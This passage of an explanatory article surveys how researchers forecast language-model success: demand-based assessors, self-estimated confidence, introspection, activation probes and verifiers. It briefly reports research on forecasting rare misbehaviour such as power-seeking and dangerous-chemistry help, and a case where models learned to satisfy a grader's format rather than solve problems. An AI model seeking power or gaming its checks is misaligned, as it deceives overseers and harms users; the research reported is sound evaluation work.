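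The team also looked at individual errors by one of the best assessors for GPT-4o. The correct answers with the lowest forecasts were to very long questions, many of them about law or engineering. One was whether an appeal court would overturn the conviction of a Detroit shop owner who took his cash to Canada each week without reporting it. The assessor predicted a 35% chance that GPT-4o would answer correctly, which it did. The wrong answers with the highest forecasts were mostly to short questions that look straightforward. This suggests that the assessor relied partly on length and subject, which only roughly indicate how hard a question is for a model.

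### Rating what a question demands

ADeLe describes a question by how much it demands of the model. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues define 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 and above:

- Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds.
- Five cover knowledge of everyday life and of the formal, natural, applied and social sciences.
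- Two cover how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it.

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess or an obvious cue gives the wrong answer. It is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four equally plausible options.

The levels are roughly logarithmic. At level 3, for example, about a thousand people should be enough for a 95% chance that at least one of them succeeds. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look, a person needs to understand that she has a false belief. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question may be level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

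GPT-4o gave 289,944 ratings to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus that five people reached after discussing their differences. The average agreement was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

Fifteen models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek then answered the questions. Their accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, a small early model, to 84% for OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded each answer against a reference. The team had removed about 12% of the original questions because the two graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. The results therefore apply to questions that are easy to mark, and are weaker evidence about tasks where competent reviewers disagree.

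### From a demand profile to a forecast

One of the questions is a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o gave it this profile:

| Level | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of the applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of the natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, unusualness |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of the formal sciences, time needed |
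| 1 | Verbal expression, awareness of what one knows |
| 0 | Forming new concepts, understanding minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of the social sciences |

Comparing these demands with a model's abilities gives a rough forecast. Zhou and colleagues define an ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences, so its chance of success on a level-4 question in that field is somewhat better than even. But the medical question also demands level 5 in the applied sciences, so a forecast based only on the model's natural-science ability would be too optimistic.

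The team's main assessor is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, that takes all 19 numbers as input. Each tree splits the training questions into groups by their demands. One group might hold questions above level 4 in applied science and above level 2 in logical reasoning. The tree's forecast for a new question is the share of training questions in the matching group that the model answered correctly, and the forest averages the trees' forecasts. If three trees gave the medical question 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 (invented figures), the forest's forecast would be 0.4.

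The profile also suggests why the model might fail, in this case a lack of medical knowledge. A user could then supply a reference text or send the question to a doctor. An embedding-based forecast of 0.4 would not indicate the reason.

The forest takes about four seconds to train on a laptop, but a capable language model has to rate every new question before the forest can make a forecast. The forecast could therefore cost more than the answer when the question is short and the model answering it is cheap.

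### How accurate the forecasts were

Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two that used only the text of the question. One was a random forest using average word embeddings. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned for about 300 GPU hours to predict success.

The table gives the AUROC for each assessor, with the calibration error in brackets. To calculate that error, the team sorted the forecasts into ten bands and averaged the gap between the forecasts and the observed success rate in each band. All figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

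| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Further-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| From new tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the Llama assessor was as good as the demand ratings at ranking successes above failures, though its probabilities were less accurate. The demand ratings did better on new tasks and especially on new benchmarks, where word embeddings were no better than guessing. This is good evidence that general descriptions of a task's difficulty predict success on new material better than the task's vocabulary does.

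The assessor's performance fell most for reasoning models. Its AUROC for o1 dropped from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning phase, it dropped from 0.882 to 0.826. Reasoning models have since become much more common and more capable, so the average AUROC of 0.747 may overstate how well the assessor would do on current ones.

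Mixing easy and hard benchmarks also makes a high AUROC easier to achieve. Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right on one benchmark and 10% on another of the same size. A forecaster gives every question in the first a 0.9 chance of being answered correctly and every question in the second a 0.1 chance. Her AUROC is 0.90, even though she can't tell which questions within either benchmark the model is more likely to get right. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an assessor that used only three surface properties (unusualness, time needed and unguessability) still scored 0.742 on familiar tasks.

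For the same reason, the difference between ADeLe's 0.84 and PredictaBoard's 0.7 doesn't measure the benefit of demand ratings. PredictaBoard's assessors had the harder task of separating questions within one benchmark. A forecaster can't look up the model's average on a new benchmark, so ADeLe's 0.747 reflects some foresight, but part of it may be an ability to tell that a whole benchmark is hard. Separate AUROC figures for each new benchmark would show how well the assessor distinguishes the questions within it.

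A model's performance on a new task can be hard to predict even when the data is familiar. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) studies models that estimate probabilities without worked examples. Their success varied widely between tasks on the same dataset. For example, a model might predict a person's income well from their census record but do badly at predicting whether they will move house.

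### The version in *Nature*

The central claim of the ADeLe study, published in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, is that ability profiles can predict a model's success on tasks it has never encountered. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) repeats this claim. Microsoft, whose researchers took part in the study, puts the accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B in its summary, *ADeLe*.

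The 88% figure is easy to misread because the preprint's AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks is also 0.88, and AUROC measures ranking, not the share of forecasts that are right. On new tasks, the AUROC is 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for the Llama model. If 88% is the share of correct forecasts, the fair comparison is with always predicting success, which would have been right 71% of the time for GPT-4o on the preprint's questions.

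### Why the forecasts are not better

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the decline on new benchmarks. Twenty benchmarks cover only some of the possible combinations of demands, so a new one may require a combination that was not in the assessor's training data. They also contain too few very hard questions. The best models often succeed even at level 5, so the assessor has few failures to learn from.

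They divide the remaining error into ignorance and noise, and consider the noise irreducible. Noise, in their account, includes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, memorized questions, random sampling in reasoning models, and sensitivity to prompt wording. They argue that mistakes in grading and in the demand ratings also lower the scores, and that the scores therefore understate how well the method works.

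Some items in that list are reducible. Memorization doesn't make a model's answers vary from run to run, and a forecaster could account for it by knowing which questions were in the training data, but developers seldom publish that information. Grading mistakes probably explain little of the error, because the team checked 100 gradings by hand and found 98 correct.

More features may not help much either. An assessor that used six of the 19 features scored 0.742 on new benchmarks, almost the same as one that used them all. The six were unguessability, knowledge of the formal sciences, forming new concepts, logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and awareness of what one knows. Either the other 13 add little, or the assessor needs more varied training questions to make use of them.

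Researchers can train a predictor on the model's internal activations as it reads the prompt, instead of adding features. PredictaBoard allows this, but none of the predictors in its 492 model-predictor pairs used activations.

### Failures that a few runs miss

A training label of "pass" usually means that the model succeeded once, or a few times. Many prompts with that label still fail occasionally. The table gives the chance that a prompt passes every run, for several failure rates, if the runs are independent:

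| Failure rate per run | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A prompt that fails one time in 20 will pass five runs in a row about three times out of four, so five clean runs are weak evidence of reliability. With 95% confidence, they rule out only failure rates above about 45%, while a hundred clean runs rule out rates above about 3%.

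*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* deals with prompts of this kind, which pass a few runs but fail in some later ones. Running every prompt hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so it helps to predict which ones deserve more runs. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 prompts have passed five runs each, and 50 of them actually fail 5% of the time. Another 20 runs of every prompt would take 20,000 runs and expose about 32 of the 50. If an assessor placed 40 of the 50 among the 200 prompts it rated most likely to fail, 20 more runs of those 200 would take 4,000 runs and expose about 26. An assessor that is far from perfect can therefore save most of the runs.

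An assessor for this purpose needs labels from many runs of each training prompt. With only one label per prompt, a prompt that fails one time in 20 usually looks the same as one that never fails.

### How often a behaviour will occur in use

A company about to release a model needs to know how many failures to expect among millions of requests. If an assessor's forecasts are calibrated, adding up the predicted probabilities of failure gives this number. A thousand requests with an average predicted success probability of 0.92 should produce about 80 failures.

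Calibration matters more than discrimination for estimating an overall success rate, because errors about individual requests can cancel out. ADeLe's average calibration error on new benchmarks was 0.037, so its estimates of overall success rates on those questions were off by no more than 3.7 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to plan how many staff should check outputs, but not to estimate the rate of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 requests, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical, because an error of that size would be hundreds of times larger than the rate.

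*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of ADeLe's co-authors, describes extending the method from abilities to propensities (what a model tends to do) as future work. Assessors for rare propensities would have few examples to learn from, since ordinary testing may produce none. If 10,000 test requests show no case of a behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 cases a day at a million daily requests.

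*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) describes a way to forecast a behaviour over more queries than were tested. The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour in response to that query. A developer can measure this probability even if the behaviour never appears. For example, if the behaviour is producing a particular text, the developer can multiply the probabilities of its tokens.

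Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, but a few have much larger ones, so the highest probability tends to rise as a developer samples more queries. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest probability among n queries, −ln(−ln p) rises roughly linearly with ln n. The approach comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

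Suppose a developer finds a highest probability of one in a million among 100 queries, and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The value of −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
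| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

In this invented case, the developer would almost certainly see nothing wrong if she ran each of her 1,000 queries once. But among a million users' queries, she should expect at least one that produces the behaviour about once in every 15 runs. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemicals and attempts to gain power.

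The forecast covers a larger sample of the same kind of query. It may fail if real users' queries differ from those in the test set, or if some users keep adjusting their queries until the model misbehaves. A developer can test a forecast by recording the expected rate before release and counting cases afterwards. To make the comparison fair, she has to use the same definition of the behaviour in the forecast and the count, and estimate how many cases her monitoring misses. She also has to keep the model and its safeguards unchanged during the count, because if she blocks a dangerous behaviour, the observed rate will be lower than the forecast even if the forecast was right.

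## What the model itself signals before it has answered

An assessor works from the prompt and a model's past results. The model may contain information that is in neither, such as whether it has memorized the date a question asks for. A forecaster can try to get that information by asking the model for an estimate or reading its activations.

### P(IK) and P(True)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had the same models make both forecasts and evaluations. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it gives any answer, of the probability that it will answer a question correctly. P(True) is its estimate of the probability that a particular answer it has already written is correct.

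The models had to learn to produce P(IK). The Anthropic team sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and counted the correct ones. They then added a component that outputs a probability and trained it together with the model. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with "I don't know", which pushed the estimate towards two-thirds. P(True) needed no further training. The team showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability of "(A)".

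The table shows how well P(IK) carried over to new tasks in the largest model (52 billion parameters). It gives the AUROC, with the Brier score in brackets. The four tasks in the last column are the first four in the table, so GSM8K's school word problems were new in both cases.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 (0.151) | 0.873 (0.145) |
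| Arithmetic | 0.928 (0.194) | 0.987 (0.042) |
| Missing word in a passage | 0.606 (0.431) | 0.853 (0.108) |
| Python functions | 0.687 (0.164) | 0.881 (0.109) |
| GSM8K | 0.624 (0.200) | 0.752 (0.121) |

The model's ranking carried over better than its probabilities did. After training on trivia alone, it ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its estimates on new tasks were mostly too low. On missing words they were so low that the Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that comes from always estimating 0.5.

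These scores also somewhat overstate how well a single run can be predicted. Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of the 30 answers were correct, which removes most of the randomness of sampling.

P(True) worked on trivia, missing words, arithmetic, GSM8K and code. Answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. P(True) shared P(IK)'s weakness. With a fixed prompt containing six examples, the model separated right answers from wrong ones quite well but rated nearly all its arithmetic answers above 0.5. Its probabilities became reasonably accurate when the prompt contained 20 examples from the task being tested. Showing the model several of its own attempts at a question also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

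The two sets of results don't show which estimate was better, because P(IK) is estimated for a question and P(True) for one answer to it. If the model answers a question correctly in 60% of runs, the best possible P(IK) is 0.6 every time. P(True) could be close to 1 for the correct answers and close to 0 for the wrong ones, but in practice the models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Models of every size judged the answers of smaller models more accurately.

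Most of these models had not been trained to act as assistants. The team briefly tested one that had, and its probabilities were badly calibrated until the team raised the temperature to 2.5.

### Asking for a probability in advance

Users of current models can ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested this on 1,140 Python tasks with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Each model gave a probability of success for every task and attempted the task in a separate conversation.

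Every model was overconfident, meaning that its average forecast was higher than the share of tasks it solved. Most still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally less overconfident or better at predicting which tasks they would solve. Among the Claude models, though, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at telling these tasks apart. Most Claude models were still worse at this than several of the GPT and Llama models.

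The researchers then made failure costly. In each of 512 trials, a model received nine offers of a coding job, one after another. It could decline each job or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. The earlier offers and results stayed in the prompt. The researchers chose jobs that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do. On average, a model that accepted every job would earn nothing, and one that predicted its results perfectly would earn 50 cents per offer.

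GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures and roughly broke even throughout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective, accepting only about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose even though its forecasts ranked the jobs no better than before. Suppose that 65% of the jobs it accepts succeed (an invented figure). If it accepts half of all offers, it earns an average of 15 cents per offer.

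Every model continued to forecast an average success rate above 50%, despite having failed half the time. Their decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so their financial losses came from the overconfident forecasts. The stated probabilities also predicted what the models chose to do, which suggests that they reflected the expectations the models acted on.

### When the model can try the task first

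The researchers ran both experiments with hidden reasoning switched off, since a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. This makes the estimate a true forecast, but only of how the model performs without reasoning. The user will probably use a model that reasons, which may succeed on different tasks.

If she leaves reasoning on and asks the model whether it can do a job, the model may attempt the job in its hidden reasoning and evaluate the result. That estimate could be more accurate than a prediction, but it may take as much computation as doing the job, and she often can't tell which of the two she received. To prevent a hidden attempt, she could limit the reasoning to far fewer tokens than the task needs, or ask about tasks that no model can complete by reasoning alone because they require tools, such as those for running code or opening files. The researchers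 took the second approach in a third experiment, which followed agents through long programming tasks.

### Forecasting what the answer will be

A model that can predict whether it will answer correctly can't necessarily predict the answer itself. It may be able to predict that it will fail to multiply two long numbers, but not which wrong number it will write. Conversely, a model might predict that it will answer "1947" but not whether that answer is right.

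In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked a model to forecast the content of its own responses. They put a prompt inside a hypothetical question, such as what the second character of its response would be if someone asked it to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct forecast is "u". They asked for a property of the response because, if they had asked for the response itself, the model could have ignored the hypothetical and just completed the prompt. They did not let the model write any reasoning first.

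Without training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The team then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To see whether the model was using anything beyond those examples, the team trained other models on the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with only 36.6% accuracy. Llama also predicted itself more accurately (48.5%) than GPT-4o predicted it (31.8%), so a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

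The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how their answers would vary. Suppose a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" in 70% of runs. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its calibration error from 23.0 to 8.7, while the model trained on another model's behaviour had an error of 21.3. The training data contained only one answer per prompt and nothing about the alternatives.

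In a further experiment, the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. GPT-4o's forecasts of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although the team had not trained it to forecast the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues conclude that models can introspect, and suggest that a model does so by internally computing its likely response and then working out the property it was asked about. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences in training data and built-in tendencies between two models could give a model an advantage at predicting itself without any introspection. It also points out that the models needed special training to show the effect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that the result may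 show access to internal information, but argue that simulating an answer is different from monitoring one's own internal states.

A forecaster doesn't need to settle that dispute, because a more accurate forecast is useful whatever produces it. She should care more about a criterion that Singh and colleagues take from Song and colleagues, that a model's self-report should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same resources or fewer. Binder's experiment doesn't meet this criterion, because an outsider can run the prompt and look at the second character. The team admits that its tasks have no practical use for this reason.

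Forecasts would save more on long responses, but the method failed on them. The trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when forecasting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. Yet Dong and colleagues' probes could predict a response's length and a story's animal from activations at the end of the prompt. The models and scoring differed, but this suggests that activations can contain information about a response that the model cannot report.

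Self-prediction also had no advantage for some shorter answers. In predicting whether Llama would give in to hints or to a user asking "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that other tests have given mixed results. It describes an experiment by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a similar result. A model could work out its own temperature setting from a sentence it had just written, but a different model could work out that setting equally well from the same sentence.

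### Reading the activations

Probes don't require the model to report anything. A linear probe that forecasts success is a logistic regression, like the simplest assessors, but its features are the model's activations. The activations at each layer and token are a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and the probe learns a weight for each number.

Lugoloobi and colleagues took activations from the last few tokens of the prompt, including the markers that tell the model to begin its reply. They trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position, then used a validation set to choose the best one and adjust its probabilities. They tested that probe once on new questions.

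The probes clearly beat predictors based on word frequencies for mathematics, but their advantage was smaller for code. The team counted a programming problem as solved if at least one of five attempts passed. Probes scored AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90 for two small coding models, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for the word-frequency predictors. The weaker of those models solved only about 48 of the 341 test problems, so the difference is uncertain. For GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model that reasons, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.71.

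The team did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code. The P(IK) results suggest that its ranking might partly carry over but that its probabilities would need correcting.

### Difficult for whom?

A probe could predict a model's success just by recognising hard questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics competitions, each with a difficulty score based on students' results. Probes trained to predict those scores had a rank correlation with them of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. For probes trained to predict the model's own success rate, the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64.

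Activations thus seem to reveal more about what students find hard than about what the model will get wrong. Part of the difference may come from measurement noise, which no probe can predict. The difficulty scores combine the results of many students, but the team estimated each of GPT-OSS-20B's success rates from five runs.

Even so, the probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the students' scores did, at every level of reasoning effort. As effort increased, difficulty for the model also matched difficulty for students less closely. The model wrote longer reasoning on problems that students find hard, including many it could solve reliably. A long reasoning trace therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the problem is hard for the model.

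At high effort, the linear probe's correlation with the success rate fell to 0.40, and a more flexible probe's was only 0.11. The information may still have been there. The probes were trained on only 640 competition problems, and a flexible probe can easily learn accidental patterns from so few.

A model-specific signal should also be absent from other models. Kadavath and colleagues tested for one using two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training data. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On those that only B answered correctly, it was 0.477 for B and 0.408 for A. Each model was more confident about the questions that only it answered correctly, but only by about six percentage points.

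Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a broader version of this test. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations on the question or another model's. The three main models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. On ordinary test sets, probes using the other model's activations predicted correctness in mathematics about as well as probes using the model's own. The same was true of factual questions for two of the three models.

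The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe could therefore predict one model's success from signs that another would succeed. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones.

Those questions put the outside probe at a disadvantage. In training, it learns that signs of success in one model usually mean the other will succeed too, but in this subset they always mean the other will fail. The result is good evidence that activations contain some information about what a particular model knows, but it probably overstates how much more accurate a forecaster would be on ordinary questions.

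Users of commercial models usually can't access the models' activations. If this result holds for larger models, they could run the prompt through an open model instead and use a probe trained on that model's activations to predict whether the commercial model will succeed.

### Forecasts from partial work

Kadavath and colleagues also found that adding material to the prompt can change the forecast, P(IK), without retraining the model. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt.

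They also gave the model the start of worked solutions to GSM8K problems, which is close to forecasting from a partly written answer. P(IK) generally rose as the model saw more of the solution. Wrong working, taken from the model's own failed attempts, produced lower estimates than correct working but still misled the model to some extent. Showing it working from an unrelated problem reduced P(IK). The estimate therefore depended on the content of the working as well as the amount, which a user needs in order to stop bad runs early.

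Long agent tasks are a harder case. The third experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Each model could use its tools up to 70 times per task, and after each use it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

For most models, the estimates did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected them to. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. For only four of the ten models, discrimination was significantly better after the agent had submitted its solution than after its first step.

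The Sonnet models' estimates show how this can happen. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved discrimination. Their confidence then rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and discrimination fell below its starting level. A rule that stops a run when confidence drops would have missed many of these failures. Several Sonnet models discriminated much better after submitting a solution and reflecting on it, so reviewing finished work may have helped in a way that continuing to work did not.

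Reasoning models were no less overconfident than the others in this experiment, and no better at discrimination. The paper also cites studies by Cash and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. These results and the Princeton agents' weak judgements of their finished work are good evidence that having more information about an attempt doesn't always help a model judge it better.

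Researchers train a probe on how earlier attempts ended, so it can use partial work without relying on the model's own estimate of its progress. The probe on looped models gave useful forecasts this way early in the reasoning.

### Prediction or readout

At the end of the prompt, the model has not yet sampled any tokens, so its activations are the same on every run apart from rounding differences. A probe at that point can at best recover the model's success rate on that prompt, and cannot tell which runs will succeed.

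The probe may detect different things depending on the length of the answer. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", the model computes the probabilities for the first word of its reply from the activations at the end of the prompt. A probe might forecast success because "Paris" already has nearly all the probability, in which case the answer is in effect already determined and the forecast is close to an evaluation.

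If the usual assumptions about complexity are right, a single pass through the model can't compute the answer to every long list of rearrangements from the A₅ problem. A probe that predicts success on these lists must use information other than the answer, such as the length of the list or the model's general skill at the task.

Several results fit this division. Ashuach and colleagues found that the advantage of a model's own activations on factual questions appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew in later ones. They interpret this as the model retrieving a fact from memory. They found no consistent advantage at any layer in mathematics, where the model usually has to work out the answer. Binder's models could forecast short responses but not long ones, which is what we would expect if they simulated the response in a single pass. These results are not conclusive, because factual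 and mathematical questions differ in many ways and long responses are harder to forecast by any method.

A more direct test would use two probes on the same activations, one to predict whether the model will succeed and the other to identify its answer. If the success probe works only on questions where the answer probe also works, it is probably detecting an answer already present in the activations. If it also works where the answer probe fails, it is probably forecasting success without relying on an answer, though a better answer probe might find one there too.

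Researchers could also alter the activations so that a wrong answer becomes the most likely one, then check whether the probe's forecast of success falls. It should fall if the forecast is based on the answer, but not if it is based on the question's topic or length.

Both experiments need a control that uses only the wording of the question. Singh and colleagues re-examined studies in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. Simple classifiers given only the input, before the model had processed it, did at least as well as the models, so success at the task was not evidence that the models had used their internal states. A probe that can't beat such a classifier is no better than an ordinary assessor and will probably have the same trouble with unfamiliar subjects.

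## How well finished outputs can be checked

A verifier checks the finished output, so unlike a probe on the prompt, it can in principle identify which runs succeeded. Verifiers differ greatly in what a pass guarantees.

### From proof checkers to human reviewers

The table lists the main kinds of verifier, starting with the strongest guarantee.

| Verifier | What approval establishes | Wrong output it can accept | Right output it can reject |
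|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | A proof of the wrong statement | A sound argument with a step left out |
| Test suite | The code gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Code that fails on an untested input | Code that lacks a detail nobody asked for |
| Reference answer | The output matches a recorded answer | A lucky guess | The same answer in another form |
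| Judge model | A model considers the output acceptable | A plausible mistake | An unusual but correct solution |
| Human reviewer | A person found no serious fault | A mistake outside her knowledge | An answer that contradicts a false belief of hers |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) calls a proof checker an oracle because it never accepts an invalid proof. But a proof checker can confirm only the statement it is given. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting function and a proof that the numbers in its output never decrease. A function that always returns an empty list meets that condition, so the checker would accept a proof for it. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but a proof checker can't detect that omission.

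Tests can also miss ordinary bugs. Stroebl and colleagues read ten programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests but failed more thorough ones. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Others mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Comparing an output with a reference answer can fail because of format alone. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models answer school mathematics problems and judge their own answers, then trained each model on the answers it had approved. For two of the models, accuracy rose by more than this selection could explain. The extra gain came from learning to put the answer where the grading program checked for it.

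Judge models and human reviewers can assess qualities that no test covers, such as whether an explanation is clear. Their approval can be wrong, so somebody has to measure how often they err. They are sometimes at least as accurate as the verifiers above them in the table. For example, an experienced programmer may spot a bug that a poor test suite misses.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a share p of a model's outputs are right. A verifier accepts a right output with probability t (true acceptance) and a wrong one with probability f (false acceptance). A share pt of all outputs are then right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are right is therefore

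pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If 20% of a model's outputs are right (p = 0.2), and a verifier accepts 95% of the right ones (t = 0.95) and 10% of the wrong ones (f = 0.1), then out of 100 outputs the verifier accepts 19 of the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. Only 19 of the 27 accepted outputs, or about 70%, are right, even though the verifier judges 91 of the 100 outputs correctly.

The same verifier's approval means much more when the model usually succeeds:

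| Model's success rate | Share of accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|
| 2% | 16% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% |

Reducing false acceptances helps far more than reducing false rejections. At a success rate of 20%, halving the false acceptance rate f to 0.05 raises the share of accepted outputs that are correct from 70% to 83%, while eliminating false rejections (t = 1) raises it only to 71%.

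One common way to use a verifier is resampling, which means running the model again until the verifier accepts something. If the runs are independent, this gives more requests an accepted output, but the accepted outputs are no more reliable:

| Maximum attempts | Right output accepted | Wrong output accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 8% | 73% |
| 5 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| 20 | 70% | 30% | 0.2% |

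With a perfect verifier, the middle column would stay at zero and the user would eventually get a right answer to every request the model can solve. With this verifier, she can never do better than 70%. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a weak model with an imperfect verifier can't match a stronger model, whatever the budget, if the stronger model's single attempts are right more often than the weak model's accepted outputs.

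The experiment used HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions per task. The benchmark's original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined which accepted solutions were correct. The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted solutions were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

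A model with a lower success rate will have more wrong solutions among its accepted ones, even if each wrong solution is no more likely to be accepted. The formula therefore predicts the fragile code seen in weaker models without assuming anything about their understanding. The team speculates that these models write fragile code because they understand the tasks less well, which may also be true.

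### When more attempts make things worse

The ceiling of 70% assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs on 100 easy requests and 5% of runs on 100 hard ones. After one attempt at each request, the same verifier accepts about 101 outputs, of which 90% are right. Most of the requests that remain are hard. If the user keeps trying until every request has an accepted output, only 66% of the accepted outputs are right.

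Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect in their data. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a solution that passed was more likely to be wrong.

Whether those extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong output does. If accepting a wrong output does c times as much harm as a right one does good, an accepted output is worth using only if its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. With that value of c, one attempt at each of the 200 requests in the example would bring a net gain equal to 48 right outputs, while unlimited attempts would bring a net loss equal to 139. In the team's experiments with four Llama and Code Llama models, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for c = 4, even with free computation, and zero when c was high enough.

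### Measuring the generation-verification gap

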